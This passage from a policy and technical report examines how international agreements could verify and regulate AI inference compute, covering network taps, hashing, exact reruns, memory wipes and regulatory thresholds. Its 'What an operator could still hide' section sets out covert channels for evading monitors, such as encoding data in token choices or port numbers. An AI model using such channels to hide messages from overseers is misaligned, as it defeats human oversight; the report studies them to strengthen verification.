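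The numbers support Scher and Thiergart on training a new model, because a 100-fold saving makes little difference when the gap is more than a million-fold. A verifier can also tighten the limit, because if text takes less than one bit per token instead of 17, a pod can serve the same users with less than a seventeenth of the bandwidth. A limit of 1 megabit per second would probably remain effective for some time if it were reviewed every year or so against the best published methods. The limit of 1 megabyte per second has much less margin.

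The limit is less reliable at preventing a site from improving an existing model. Low-rank adaptation uses updates far smaller than full gradients, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a limit would stop it. Reinforcement learning is even harder to block, and a site could produce synthetic data under any limit that permits ordinary serving.

### Whether chips sold for inference can train

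If a chip could run models but not train them, inspectors would only need to confirm which chips a site contained. Several companies now sell chips specifically for inference, but they design them to generate text quickly and cheaply, not to prevent training.

Scher and Thiergart considered inference products including Amazon's Inferentia, Groq's chips and Etched's Sohu. They conclude that an owner could adapt some of these for training without much effort, and cite a 2023 blog post in which someone did this with Inferentia. Others may already be unsuitable for training, for instance because they can only perform operations in an inflexible order. A chip would count as evidence that no large training run is taking place only if its designers made it particularly bad at training. They estimate that this would take one to four years, and warn that a determined government would work hard to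 get around the restriction.

#### Google's TPUs

Google designed the TPU 8t for training and the 8i for inference, but according to Vahdat, both can run other kinds of work. The 8i's specifications are consistent with this. According to daily.dev, it has 288 GB of main memory and its links to other chips carry 19.2 terabits per second. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, one chip could hold the data needed to train a model with up to 18 billion parameters, not counting intermediate results. Its links can carry about nine times the traffic that a whole server would need to train DeepSeek-R1. The 8i also supports PyTorch and JAX, software frameworks that developers commonly use for training.

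The product names are also becoming less informative. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists two further systems, the 8i Max and the 8tx. The 8tx has the training chip's letter in its name, but Google Cloud offers it for "secure and confidential inference", so an inspector who classified chips by name could easily misclassify it.

#### Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is a stronger candidate. Groq designed its chips, which it calls language processing units (LPUs), to run models and not to train them, according to Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026*. They keep data in very fast memory on the chip and lack the large separate memory that a GPU uses. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the LPX was in full production.

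| | Groq 3 chip | LPX rack of 256 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fast on-chip memory | 500 MB | 128 GB |
| Slower DDR5 memory | – | 12 TB |
| Speed of links between chips | 2.5 TB per second | 640 TB per second |

At 16 bytes per parameter, one chip's fast memory is large enough to train a model of only about 31 million parameters, and a whole rack's is large enough for 8 billion. Storing the intermediate results of training would reduce both figures. This is a serious limitation, but the rack's DDR5 memory could in principle hold the weights, gradients and optimizer data for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which total about 10.7 TB. Training from this memory would be much slower, though Nvidia's figures are not enough to estimate well how much slower. The links between chips would not hinder training, because they are as fast as the TPU 8i's.

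The other possible barrier is the fixed order of operations. Jon Peddie Research says that Groq gives up some of the flexibility of ordinary chips so that its compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions, can schedule all the work in advance. This resembles the inflexibility that Scher and Thiergart had in mind. But a training step is also a predictable sequence, repeated hundreds of thousands of times. A fixed schedule would make training awkward if the compiler did not support backward passes, but a well-funded owner might be able to write one that did. The strength of this barrier will remain unknown until someone makes a serious attempt to train a large model on these chips.

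The question matters less for a whole site, because the LPX works alongside GPUs. Nvidia sells it as an addition to its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that Nvidia describes as "flexible, general-purpose". The GPUs read the prompts, and the two kinds of chip then generate each token together. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 alone would fill the fast memory of more than five LPX racks, which is one reason to keep GPUs beside them. An inspector who found LPX racks at a site would therefore expect to find GPUs that can train models in the same building, and would still have to limit the connections between those GPUs.

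## Checking what a cluster has actually run

Power readings and slow connections can give a verifier good reason to think that a site is not training a model. They do not show which model the site runs, or whether the model's weights change every few minutes, as they would if the site were generating rollouts. A verifier has to check the work itself to find that out.

An operator can make two kinds of claim about that work. A positive claim states that a particular job ran, meaning that a specific model produced a specific answer to a specific prompt, while a negative claim states that nothing else ran. The verifier can test a positive claim by running the job again. A negative claim is much harder to test, because an accurate record of a million requests is compatible with a hidden training run in the next rack. To test it, the verifier has to establish that the declared work left no computing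 capacity for anything else.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide each of these tasks in two. To check declared work, the verifier must confirm that the models and outputs were produced as the operator claims, and that the models, data and code follow the rules. To rule out undeclared work, it must account for all use of the known data centres and confirm that there are no hidden ones.

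### Recording the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, sets out a design for recording everything that crosses a data centre's boundary. The checking process has five steps:

1. A network tap copies all the traffic that enters or leaves the site.
2. The tap calculates a hash of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A hash is a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the data or find different data that matches it.
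3. The operator stores the traffic, with a note of which prompts and answers each hash covers.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must deliver the matching data to a secure facility, which calculates the hash again.
5. Machines in the facility run the declared model on the recorded prompt and compare the result with the recorded answer.

Once the verifier holds a record's hash, the operator can't change that record without being caught. The operator also doesn't know in advance which records the verifier will check, so all of them have to be accurate.

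Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the site sends answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator must bring both prompts to the facility. Grouping more packets under each hash means fewer hashes to store but more work per check. With a single hash for a month's traffic, the verifier would have to repeat a month's computation.

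Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light and contain no processor, give the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the operator can confirm that the verifier receives only correct hashes. Naci Cankaya, a co-author of the ICML paper, applies the same principle to the rerunning facility in a working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Each side brings its own machines, and the two sets check each other's results. The machine that reruns a job receives the prompt but not the recorded answer, so it can't fake a match by copying it.

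The ICML design has not been built, but the engineering company Amodo Design tested one part of the idea for *Network Traffic Hashing*. Engineers sent traffic over a 400-gigabit link to an ordinary server with a 32-core processor. The server could hash packets of 1,500 bytes or more as fast as they arrived, but it could not keep up with the smallest packets, which are 64 bytes. A network processor would take up less space on each link than a server, but it hashed only about 162 gigabits per second.

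With 1,500-byte packets, only algorithms that use a secret key kept up. These suit a tap that only the verifier controls, but in the ICML design the operator also calculates the hashes, and an operator who knew the key might be able to forge records. BLAKE3, the only keyless algorithm in the live test, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets. Specialised chips may solve this. The ICML paper estimates that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could handle 400 gigabits per second with a standard keyless algorithm.

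Storage looks affordable. The ICML paper estimates that a year's output from a cluster of 100,000 Hopper chips would fill 1,260 petabytes of disk, assuming the site sends each token separately in a wrapper of about 200 bytes. That storage would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. The paper treats prompts as negligible, which is wrong for coding agents. At four bytes per token, the median request in SemiAnalysis's test has about 570 kB of input and only 89 kB of output, even with the wrappers. Most of that input repeats earlier requests, though, so the operator could store the repeated parts once.

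### Why a few hundred checks can be enough

If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a 95 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1 percent of records, the verifier needs:

k = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

That means 299 checks, whether there are a million records or a billion, because the formula does not include the total number of records.

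| False records | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Same share of the example site |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 950 H100e |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 95 H100e |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9.5 H100e |

The last column gives the capacity that an operator could free for other work by inventing that share of the records. It assumes that every record represents the same amount of computation.

The checks themselves take little computation. In the middle estimate for the example site, each request has 25,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 generated ones, and the site answers about 3 billion requests a day. If they all go to DeepSeek-V3, rerunning 299 of them takes:

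2 × 37 billion × 26,000 × 299 ≈ 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP

One H100e could do that much arithmetic in about half an hour at 30 percent of its 16-bit peak, although the model is too large to fit in one chip's memory.

Sampling works against an operator who has to cheat on a fixed share of the work, but it is poor at catching rare events. If the operator needed to falsify only 1,000 of a day's 3 billion records, the verifier would have to make about 9 million checks for the same 95 percent chance of catching one. The operator could use a thousand false records to send a stolen password or a short message out of the site, but not to hide a large training run.

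The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If reruns detected only half of the false records checked, the verifier would need 598 checks instead of 299. The verifier also has to count missing records as false, since the operator could otherwise discard incriminating ones.

### Why a rerun gives a different answer

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost in the rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

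On a real server, the order depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch, which changes from moment to moment. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

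#### Tolerating small differences

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, allows small mismatches and checks for large ones. A model gives every possible next token a score. Inference software usually adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same random numbers, so any disagreement must come from the scores.

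The verifier runs the prompt and the recorded answer through the model in one pass, which is several times faster than generating the answer again. At each position, it compares the recorded token with the one the model would have generated. More than 98 percent match. Where they differ, the verifier measures how far the recorded token's score fell below the other token's. Rounding causes small gaps, while a different model or different settings cause larger ones.

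After about 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a cheaper version that stored its weights in 4 bits. Subtler changes were harder to detect. When honest operators could use either of two types of chip, innocent differences varied more, and a slight change in how randomly one model chose its words was hard to distinguish from them.

Another method checks fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and needs as few as two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. But it confirms only that the calculations match the text, not that the model generated the text. An operator could write any text, run it through the declared model and record a valid fingerprint.

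#### Reproducing the rounding

The alternative is to repeat the original calculation exactly, rounding errors included. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that standard inference software gives identical results every time under identical conditions. The operator has to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the model is divided among the chips
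- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the last of these changes while a server is running, and it takes one number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In one part of a small Qwen3 model, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. A verifier may therefore not need the operator's type of chip.

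The exceptions were a few models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order they became ready. Training software does this more often, and Cankaya tested only inference on Nvidia chips. The imitation program also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, although Cankaya expects it could.

Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because operators use many combinations of chips and software. That is true for a customer checking a cloud provider from outside. But an agreement could require operators to keep the five records, and exact reruns would then be the better choice because they eliminate the innocent differences that could conceal dishonest ones.

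Rounding errors change with the batch size, so they might reveal that an operator secretly added requests to a batch. This evidence would be weak for prompt reading at the example site, where prompts average 25,000 tokens in the middle estimate. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting the rounding errors in prompt reading once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software gives the same result at any batch size, which removes the evidence. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding errors still vary with batch size.

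#### What a match proves

A matching rerun is evidence that a job ran as declared. The verifier still has to decide whether the agreement allows that job, for example by comparing the weights with a list of approved models. A job that used an approved model to generate synthetic training data would still pass that comparison.

### Accounting for the remaining capacity

The verifier tests the negative claim through compute accounting, which means adding up the confirmed work and comparing it with what the chips could have done in the same time.

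The gap can be large at an honest site. In the middle estimate, the example site runs at 75 percent of its capacity on average. The unused quarter equals about 24,000 H100e. Running at half their peak speed, these could do the arithmetic of DeepSeek-V3's main training run in a little over three days. The verifier therefore has to check idle time too, perhaps with the timed puzzles and memory tests that Monfared and colleagues developed.

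Busy chips can also have spare capacity. Memory speed limited the text-generating servers in the LMSYS test, so an account that counted only FLOP would leave about nine-tenths of their capacity unexplained. Hidden work would have to share the memory with the declared work and would probably slow it down, but the verifier would notice only if it knew how fast the declared work should have run. The system overview proposes simulating the site's chips and memory to estimate that speed. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best possible speed and power use as an unsolved research problem.

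Power readings do not rule out all hidden work. Even with their strictest checks, Kimpson, Baker and Graham could not rule out hidden work using 6 percent of the compute. Across the example site, that would be 5,700 H100e, enough for the same training run in about two weeks.

### Wiping the memory

A training run has to store its results somewhere. If a verifier could regularly erase a server's memory and reload only approved models, a hidden run would lose any results it had not yet sent out. However, it is hard to prove that the server has erased everything.

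Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to wipe a server's memory by filling it. The verifier sends a short random seed, from which the server calculates enough data to fill all its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. In Amodo's version for main memory, recreating a missing entry takes at least 65,536 calculations, and the processor can do only about 40,900 in a millisecond. The server can therefore answer in time only if it has stored the data, which leaves no room for anything else. The server must fill all its memory at once, because otherwise an operator could move hidden data from one part to another.

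In discussions of AI verification, Amodo's work sometimes appears as a test in which wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 TB unwiped. Amodo did not wipe a rack. Its engineers filled a single 1 TB disk, which took about 1 hour and 35 minutes because the disk slowed down sharply after the first 12 GB or so. They then scaled this up to a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage:

15 × 95 minutes ≈ 24 hours

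This assumes the disks fill one after another. Amodo notes that filling them in parallel might be faster, and that newer disks would probably fill faster.

A commentator calculated the figure of more than 100 TB by multiplying Amodo Design's estimate of the memory that a wipe can't reach in one system by the number of systems in a rack, so it isn't a measurement either. Most of this memory is spare flash inside the disks, which a server can't normally use but an operator might reach by rewriting the disks' internal software. Amodo Design expects less than 1 GiB to remain unwiped with a minimal operating system, though that seems to leave out the spare flash.

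Both problems come from the disks, so the obvious solution is to keep the disks outside the servers that run models. Amodo estimates about 43 minutes for a GB200 compute tray (the unit that holds a few of a rack's chips) without disks. That figure is also an extrapolation, from tests on a server with H200s.

A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3 percent of a site's time but do little against reinforcement learning. Even with a network limit of 1 megabyte per second, a verifier would have to wipe the servers about every three hours to erase each compressed weight update for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 before it fully arrived, which would take up nearly a fifth of the servers' time. At 100 megabytes per second, updates would arrive too quickly for wiping to help.

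### Six layers of evidence

Taps, reruns and wipes all need new equipment, and any of them could fail. Baker and colleagues recommend combining six layers of verification, three technical and three based on people.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own work for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
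| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Reruns check declared jobs, and power readings check that they add up | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
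| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent and think each could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. Taps and sensors are less independent of each other, because both rely on trusted computers to analyse the evidence. If one side compromised those computers, it could defeat both layers. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could still expose a violation, which is a good reason to include them even in a highly technical system.

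The layers also differ in how soon governments could use them. Whistleblower and interview programmes need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

The ICML paper estimates that a small team could build a demonstration of its boundary device in a few months. The device follows several earlier proposals, including the "digital perimeters" of Harack and colleagues (2025), which would also commit an operator to a record of a cluster's traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping the copper cables inside a rack would require at least a year of development before manufacturing could begin. According to the notes to *Fides*, an open-source program for testing such checks, Amodo has graded most of the engineering projects its approach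 needs as either not started or not on track.

### What an operator could still hide

A tap records every packet, but an operator can hide messages in details that look innocent, such as the port number a computer chooses when it opens a connection. At 1,000 connections a second, one hidden bit in each would add up to about 10 MB a day. The ICML design closes this channel by overwriting such fields with random numbers that both sides generate together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries very little information. Faked hardware failures could still carry a message, but only about a thousand bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips.

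The text of the answers is a much larger channel. When a verifier tolerates rounding differences, an operator can encode a message by choosing among the acceptable tokens. The ICML paper estimates the capacity of this channel at about 0.1 bits per token. The example site generates about 35 million tokens per second in the middle estimate, so an operator who controlled every answer could smuggle out about 430 kB per second, enough for 11 rollouts per second of 10,000 tokens each, or almost a million rollouts a day. The best argument for requiring exact reruns is that they would remove most of this channel.

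The design does not limit hidden information entering the cluster, so an operator could disguise new weights as images or long prompts from customers. Exact reruns would also help here, because answers from undeclared weights would not match, and the operator would struggle to get anything useful out. Radio signals and power lines could bypass the tap in both directions, so the verifier also needs to guard the building.

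No check at a declared site can reveal a hidden cluster that trains on the site's rollouts. Neither the ICML paper nor the system overview offers a way to find one. Governments would have to rely on chip records, intelligence and whistleblowers. Strict checks at declared sites would still make a hidden cluster less useful, because rollouts would be harder to get from those sites.

### Confidentiality and cost

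An operator has good reason to worry about what the verifier could learn from hashes. Hashes hide long texts well, but a verifier could recover short ones by hashing every likely phrase and looking for matches. The ICML paper estimates that a single specialised chip could uncover meaningful text of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Computing each hash over at least ten tokens would prevent this.

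The rerunning facility is a greater risk because it handles prompts, answers and weights in readable form. A strict limit on outgoing data can prevent the theft of a whole model because the model is so large. The limit does much less to protect a customer's secret or a training method, which may fit in a few sentences. The system overview therefore proposes keeping the facility on the operator's premises and releasing only short results in an agreed format, after the operator has seen them.

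Zero-knowledge proofs could one day make the facility unnecessary. They let an operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Karvonen and colleagues consider them impractical, because proving one forward pass of Llama 2 13B took 803 seconds and proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. But a verifier who checks only a sample of passes does not need a proof of every token. The system overview calculates that one GPU could produce about 108 single-pass proofs a day, so three could prove a sample of 299 in a day. Proofs for today's much larger models would take considerably longer.

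Most of the equipment is cheap compared with an AI data centre. Cankaya estimates that taps at the outer boundary would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the site, and taps on the fast optical links inside it about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. The inner taps would probably record only random samples, because those links carry too much data to capture in full. Frequent memory wipes would cost far more than the taps, because the chips bring in no revenue while they are being checked.

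## Choosing rules that cover inference

The value of any of these checks depends on the rule it enforces. To compare the possible rules, suppose that the example site does one of three things:

- **Public service:** it runs a chatbot and coding tools for the public.
- **Internal research:** it runs an unreleased model, only for its owner's research.
- **Rollouts:** it generates rollouts for a trainer in another country.

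In each case, the owner is a large laboratory whose model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the same as DeepSeek-V3. This is below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

### The case for leaving inference alone

Most inference is ordinary use. In the middle estimate, the example site answers about 3 billion requests a day, so a rule that sent one in a million to a human reviewer would create 3,000 reviews a day at this site alone. Caputo (2025) points out that rules based on pre-training kept the burden on large companies, which could best bear it, and away from users. A badly designed inference rule would lose that advantage.

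HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, shows how far the burden can spread. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), it would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology come largely from many people experimenting with it, and that paperwork discourages this experimentation.

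These are good arguments against regulating individual uses, but they are much weaker against placing duties on the few companies that own sites of this size. They hardly apply in the second and third cases, where the site has no outside users. Leaving all inference unregulated would also exempt a site that did four-fifths of a training run's computing.

### A lower training threshold

Legislators could set a lower training compute threshold for models built to use a lot of inference compute. By most estimates, using 10 to 100 times more inference compute makes up for about 10 times less training compute. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would therefore cover many models that could match a 10^25 FLOP model by running for longer. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

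This option needs no new checking methods, but it would cover many more models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Limiting the rule to models "built for heavy inference" would not exclude many of them, since the other leading developers quickly copied o1's approach.

The threshold would also need frequent revision. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a threshold of 10^24 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after three years to catch equally capable models. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more small companies above any fixed threshold. Ball's 2024 *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional, describes how raising the threshold spares small companies but misses small models that have become as capable as earlier large ones.

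The EU can adjust its thresholds more easily than California can. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the European Commission can amend those in the AI Act by delegated act, while California's law requires only an annual reassessment. The Center prefers a definition based on capabilities, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would keep up to date. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

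Internal research exposes another weakness. If agents at the example site discover a more efficient design, the owner could use it to train a better model with less than 10^24 FLOP, which would fall below even the lower threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether such a model should count because a covered model helped to design it, and what should happen if people also contributed. A legislature could answer these questions, but applying the answers would require detailed knowledge of how the laboratory works.

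### Capability tests with a large inference budget

A regulator could instead require developers to test a model with as much inference compute as its users can buy. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice already asks for capability tests with a large inference budget. Caparelli Piochi proposes three technical annexes to it:

1. The provider declares the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model.
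2. The provider tests for dangerous capabilities at that budget.
3. For high-risk applications, the provider keeps the model's full reasoning and shows it to auditors on request.

The first two would fix a real problem, since many models keep improving well beyond the budgets that evaluators normally use. But a per-call limit is the wrong measure for agents, because an agent that makes 300 calls of up to 100,000 tokens each can use 30 million tokens on one task. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents may make hundreds of calls, so the declaration should cover the whole task as well.

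A large laboratory has enough compute to run such tests. A thousand attempts of 100 million tokens each, the largest budget in the AI Security Institute's study, would take the example site about 48 minutes at its middle rate of 35 million generated tokens per second. Small developers would find the tests much harder to afford. Ordinary users would notice little unless a provider lowered its maximum token budget to avoid testing at a higher one.

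The tests work best for models served to the public, because the provider controls how much compute they use. If the duty to test began only at release, it wouldn't cover internal research, so the rule would have to apply before extensive internal use. When a site generates rollouts for training, testing the finished model would show what the training had achieved but not that the site had contributed. Developers of open models can't know how much compute a host or user will use. Caparelli Piochi would require them to disclose the relevant information in the documentation published with the model.

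### Duties on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer the main target of regulation. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. They leave open which duties the law should impose and stress that the $1 billion threshold is only an illustration.

They compare AI companies with banks. A regulator can approve a medicine as a product because it changes little after leaving the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Similarly, an AI company may have a safe model but fail to protect a dangerous algorithm, screen its staff or notice someone sabotaging its safety systems. Duties on the company can cover these failures, as well as cases where a company combines many small models, none of which would cross a training threshold.

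The $1 billion trigger would work well for two of the three cases. OpenAI's spending in 2025 implied a price of about $1.70 per H100e per hour, so a year's use of the example site would cost:

95,000 × 8,760 × $1.70 ≈ $1.4 billion

If the owner used the site only for research or rollouts, that site alone would bring the owner under the law, even if the owner had no revenue. This trigger therefore closes the gap left by California's revenue test. If the site only served the public, its running costs would not count as research and development. The laboratory would probably still qualify through its other spending, but a company that only hosted other developers' models would not.

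Regulators could check spending from accounts and cloud bills, which is much easier than measuring the compute behind a model. They would need to add up the spending of related companies, or a laboratory could avoid the rule by dividing its research among subsidiaries. A developer that achieved frontier results for less than $1 billion would also escape it. Users and small companies would face almost no direct burden.

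Rules for companies have attracted some political interest. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is actively considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would have the force of law and bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a supervising agency and then to federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle development.

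### Records kept by cloud providers

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records of large customers, verifying what those customers do, and refusing service to those who break the rules. Governments already give some companies similar duties. Airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board, and banks keep records to prevent money laundering.

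A basic record would show who rented the chips, how many and for how long. With some technical data, the provider could estimate how much computation the customer used and whether it was for training or inference. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not establish what data the customer trained on or whether it had run a particular safety test. For internal research, the record might show a very large inference job but not what the agents were researching.

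Heim and colleagues include companies that supply their own computing, so that a laboratory can't avoid the rules by using its own data centre. This matters here because the laboratory owns the example site in all three cases. The laboratory would also keep records about itself, so a regulator would need a way to check them. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer only a ready-made model, which spares people who use a chatbot or buy tokens.

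Customers could avoid a size threshold by splitting their work. Hyperdimensional warned that a developer might divide a training run among three or four facilities to stay below the threshold at each. Splitting a training run was technically difficult in 2024, but splitting inference is easy. A regulator would need to add up each customer's use across all providers, which shell companies would make difficult.

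Executive Order 14110, now revoked, had begun to create such a system. It directed cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep records on domestic customers above a frontier threshold as well. They warned that customers may move to places with less oversight unless other countries adopt similar rules, and that foreign governments may distrust American providers who monitor them.

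### Registering or capping clusters

A register based on capacity would cover the example site in all three cases, because it doesn't depend on what the chips are doing. Registration costs users almost nothing, and officials can check it against power, purchase and import records. The register would give a regulator a list of places to inspect, but would not show whether a site was serving the public or generating rollouts.

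A cap would be much more burdensome. If a government let the example site run only half its chips, the owner could keep its research agents running and serve fewer customers. To keep the burden from falling mostly on the public, the cap would need limits on each kind of work, and the government would have to know what the chips were running to enforce them.

H100e is a poor guide to how many agents a site can run, so both a register and a cap should account for chip models and memory as well as arithmetic speed.

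### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted the most detailed rule for clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop the training of more capable general models but let people keep using existing ones. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions made by its technical body.

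The draft sets three training thresholds. The times below assume chips running at half their peak 16-bit speed.

| Training compute | Rule | Time to reach it at the example site | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Above this, inspectors monitor the run and only approved methods are allowed | 3.5 minutes | 2 weeks |
| 10^23 FLOP | Above this, no further training of models that predate the agreement | 35 minutes | 5 months |
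| 10^24 FLOP | Above this, no training at all | 6 hours | 4 years |

The middle threshold exists because many older models exceed 10^24 FLOP and their weights are already public. Governments can't realistically stop people from running those models, but they can stop large modifications. The draft therefore has no threshold for inference.

#### Which clusters it covers

A covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100e of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of chip memory, which is what 16 H100s contain. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one set if they meet any of three conditions:

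- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second.
- A network lets them perform work together.

The example site is about 5,900 times the size limit. The owner could not avoid the limit by dividing the site into pods with slow connections, because chips in the same building count together. That tactic could have worked under the American order of 2023. Moving the chips into many small buildings would also fail if they still worked together, and the draft forbids splitting up clusters to avoid the rule.

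MIRI added the memory limit to make it harder to spread illegal training across many small clusters, but the limit also helps govern inference, where memory often matters more than arithmetic. Five of Google's TPU 8i chips, with 288 GB each, would exceed it whatever their speed. The limits still allow substantial unmonitored use. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB, so a small company could run it on 16 H100s without being inspected.

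#### How it permits inference

Owners of larger clusters would have to move them into declared facilities. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would normally require approval and 14 days' notice. The technical body could also order a country to consolidate its chips at fewer sites, so owners could no longer spread inference over many small ones.

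The chips could then run models under continuous monitoring. Inspectors could combine cameras, power and network measurements, the operator's declarations and reruns of declared work. They could also limit the chips' arithmetic speed, memory speed or number formats, in addition to their connections. A moderate limit on arithmetic speed would usually barely slow text generation, whereas a limit on memory speed would slow it almost in proportion.

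Public service could continue at the example site under these conditions. Rollouts could not continue for long, because the draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning. Running at 30 percent of its 16-bit peak, the site would pass the limit of 10^23 FLOP for an older model in about an hour if the rollouts count toward the total. If only the weight updates count, it would take about four hours, so the legal distinction hardly matters for a site this large.

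Internal research is the hardest case. The owner could run an existing unreleased model, but the draft bans research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, including work on better inference methods. MIRI expects governments to enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research. Those methods would be less effective if 26,000 agents at one site can do some of it. Inspectors would then need to read the agents' instructions and results as well as talk to the staff.

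#### The assumption behind it

MIRI's draft works only if existing models are safe to run. MIRI acknowledges that if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference, or do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. OpenAI's reported results for its research agents fall well short of automating AI development, but they make the assumption look less secure than it did when MIRI wrote the draft in 2025.

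MIRI also accepts that the agreement would mean giving up useful capabilities and the American lead in AI, imposing costs on industry and markets, and risking leaks of sensitive information. It argues that racing toward superintelligence is worse. Someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely could reasonably find these sacrifices far too great. MIRI says governments do not yet have the political will for the full agreement and proposes introducing it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

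### Controls on chips and remote access

Export controls restrict who can obtain chips or models. American controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them have affected dozens of countries. Export controls can prevent a site like the example from being built in a restricted country, but they do not limit what an authorised owner runs.

A foreign customer may also be able to rent chips without importing them. MIRI's draft would generally deny chip sales to countries outside the agreement but let those countries use monitored chips remotely. If that proved too risky, members could ban those countries from renting chips or from using models over the internet. Banning model use would affect far more people, including ordinary users with no role in AI development.

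The United States has already used export controls on models that customers were using. According to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis of the administration's "de facto" licensing system, the Commerce Department used them in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. This restricted inference much more directly than a training threshold would, and it affected every customer of those models.

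In October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese laboratory would therefore need permission to put a restricted model on the example site if the site were abroad, whether for service, research or rollouts. It could serve the same foreign customers from a site in China without permission. Models that are already public are exempt, so a foreign host could keep running DeepSeek-V3.

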